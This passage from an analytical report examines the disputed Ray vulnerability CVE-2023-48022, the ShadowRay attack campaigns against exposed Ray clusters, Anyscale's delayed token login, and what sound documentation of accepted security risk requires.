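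Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users "the facade of security" and make them careless about their networks. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection. Anyscale might not call this accepting a risk, since it denied there was a vulnerability, but it knew what a stranger could do and left that possibility open.

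The CVE catalogue marks the entry "disputed", which means that someone contests it and the catalogue's maintainers take no side. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) reproduces the record, which includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

Oligo found that many scanners ignored entries labelled as disputed, and that the OSV database did not list the Ray entry in March 2024. The database now lists it. The scanning company Tenable dates its check, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), to 19 April, almost five months after the CVE entry appeared.

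Even a team that saw the entry could have misread it. It names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a tool that compares version numbers could pass a newer release with the same open interface. There was also no fixed version, so a team that responds to warnings by updating had nothing to install. Shodan's *CVE-2023-48022* gives an EPSS score of 0.918, or about a 92% chance of exploitation within 30 days. A firm that ranked flaws by that score would have put this one near the top of its list, unless it had already filtered out disputed entries.

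### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

Oligo reported the first campaign in March 2024. It found thousands of Ray servers exposed to the internet and hundreds of compromised clusters, most with many machines. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before the CVE entry existed. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

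The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole scrambled copies of passwords, and the clusters exposed database credentials and keys for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion, which is not an estimate of the victims' losses. That sum would rent about 1,160 machines for a year at the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 each.

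The number of exposed servers is uncertain too. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted only 315 affected hosts on 28 March and reported that 77% of them had an exposed login page. Ray had no login at the time, so the two companies were probably counting different things.

It is also unclear whether anyone altered a victim's models. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an entry in its incident database, lists corrupted models among the harms that had already happened, but Oligo wrote only that attackers could have affected victims' models.

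*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published by Oligo on 18 November 2025, described a second campaign in which a different group was exploiting the same weakness, possibly since September 2024. The group limited its mining programs to about 60% of a cluster's processing power to avoid notice, and used captured clusters to attack other websites and find more victims. One victim's cluster had over 1,000 machines and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which the researchers describe as everything the company had worked on for several years.

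By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many were real or how many had been taken over. Even if nine in ten were decoys, the remaining 23,000 would be several times the few thousand that Oligo saw in 2024.

### What Anyscale changed

After the first campaign, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. This was useful because it tested the assumption behind the company's decision, though Anyscale warned that a clean result was no guarantee.

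Anyscale took longer to add a login. Saglam (2025) announced it for the company in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, and called it "a missing layer". The login requires each request to carry a token, a secret that all the machines in a cluster share. Ray 2.52.0 introduced it on 26 November, almost exactly two years after Anyscale had promised it, but left it off by default.

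The security company VulnCheck recorded that default as a new vulnerability. The CVE programme rejected the entry in December, partly because it overlapped with the disputed one. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the other reason was that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the "vendor's product security model", the assumption Ray's critics were disputing.

Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turns the login on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. An engineer who starts a cluster from the command line without a token gets a warning, but the cluster is still open. According to Ray's documentation, the login will become the default everywhere in version 2.61.

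### Can a maker be responsible for every misuse?

Anyscale's best defence is that no vendor can secure its software against every misuse. Many useful programs are dangerous on an open network. Ray's *Security* page warns that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster," and people who put Ray on the internet were ignoring that instruction. If the makers of free software had to prevent every careless installation, they would publish much less of it.

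The company was also right that a login can't replace a protected network. Ray's tokens never expire, and Ray stores them unencrypted by default. They also travel unencrypted unless the user adds protection, so an eavesdropper could copy one.

But this misuse was easy to foresee, and Ray's instructions made it more likely. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a popular system for managing clusters, encouraged users to make the dashboard available on all of a machine's network connections. A firewall that blocks outside traffic would still keep the dashboard off the internet, but following the guide removed one barrier. Anyscale also knew that a login was practical, because it already used one on the clusters it hosted for paying customers.

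A trusted network might not protect even people who never exposed Ray to the internet. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a separate flaw in versions before 2.52.0. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop and visited a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari could unknowingly let the page send commands to Ray through the browser. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam calls the token login a "direct and effective control" against such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier worry about a facade.

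The defence therefore shows that Ray wasn't simply broken. It doesn't justify taking two years to offer an optional login, because Anyscale could have prevented the most common misuse without preventing every other kind.

Ray's maker may have delayed adding a login partly because users bear most of the loss from not having one. As an invented example, suppose a login costs $2 million to build and support, and its absence costs 1,000 users $20,000 each. The users lose $20 million, ten times the cost of the login, but the maker of free software usually owes them nothing, so accepting the risk costs it little.

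### What sound acceptance requires

Accepting a risk can be sensible, for example if a university laboratory runs Ray without a login on an isolated network that holds only public data. To be sound, the decision needs a named person with authority, a written reason, the assumptions it depends on, a review date, and a trigger for reopening it sooner. The table compares Anyscale's public statement of November 2023 with a record the laboratory might keep.

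| Requirement | Anyscale's statement | The laboratory's record |
|---|---|---|
| Named person with authority | "The Anyscale Team" | The head of computing, who can pay for changes or shut the cluster down |
| Written reason | Ray is meant to run code, and a login might give false confidence | Adding a login now would interrupt a month of experiments |
| Assumptions | Untrusted machines can't reach the cluster | Only four known machines can reach it, and it holds no private data |
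| Review date | None, although it promised a login in "a future release" | 30 June |
| Trigger for reopening | None | An outside scan finds the dashboard, someone adds private data, or attackers start exploiting the weakness |

Anyscale's public statement gave a clear reason for accepting the weakness and a clear assumption, which is more than many suppliers provide. But it set no date or trigger for a review, so it did not oblige the company to reconsider when the assumption proved wrong. Anyscale may have kept a fuller record internally.

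The person who signs the risk acceptance must be able to spend money or stop the activity, because otherwise they are only reporting the risk. Writing down the assumptions lets someone else test them. For example, the laboratory could scan its network from outside every week, and a single open port would show that the reason for accepting the risk no longer held.

Review dates catch gradual changes, such as a growing number of exposed servers, and triggers catch sudden ones. If Anyscale had set "attackers are exploiting this" as a trigger, it would have had to reopen the decision by March 2024, 20 months before it released the login. It might still have decided to wait, but would have had to explain why the original assumption was good enough.

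In MANAGE 1.4, NIST advises recording residual risks and disclosing them downstream, which covers part of this. Disclosure goes beyond the five requirements, and NIST suggests that it include known limitations and what safe operation requires. The entry sets no review date and no trigger for reopening a decision, though its optional questions cover who will re-verify a system after deployment and how often updates will be communicated.

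By that standard Anyscale did fairly well, since it documented the limitation and published instructions for safe use. But it did not make sure that the people who carried the risk knew about it.

### How users carried the risk unknowingly

The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the CVE entry and did not know about the jobs interface. Some companies probably didn't know they used Ray, since many AI products include it or depend on it, as Lumelsky and Elbaz point out. Like people whose systems automatically installed the newest LiteLLM, these companies had a risk that nobody there had knowingly accepted.

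The furniture shop could lose its customers' data through Ray without ever having heard of it. Suppose its vendor hires a small company to fine-tune the assistant on old customer chats, and that company uses Ray on rented machines with the dashboard open. A thief who found the dashboard could copy the chats, including customers' names and addresses. Anyscale has publicly accepted this risk, but in this example the small company missed the warning and the vendor never asked about it.

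Relying on the vendor's general assurances, as most firms in the UK financial survey did, would not have helped much, because the vendor didn't know either. Firms would do better to ask which components have no login by default and who checked that outsiders can't reach them.

Companies in the middle of the chain can also stop passing the risk on to their customers. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI software, noted that Ray's documentation makes developers and platform providers responsible for security. It built network isolation and authentication into its own product, so customers get both by default.

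From version 2.61, Ray requires a login by default. A user who wants to run without one has to switch it off on every machine, and Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. Users can still accept the risk, but they are much less likely to do so by accident.

The change will take time to reach users. Ray versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up at least 53% of downloads in a recent quarter, according to pepy.tech, and all of them include the login but have it off by default.
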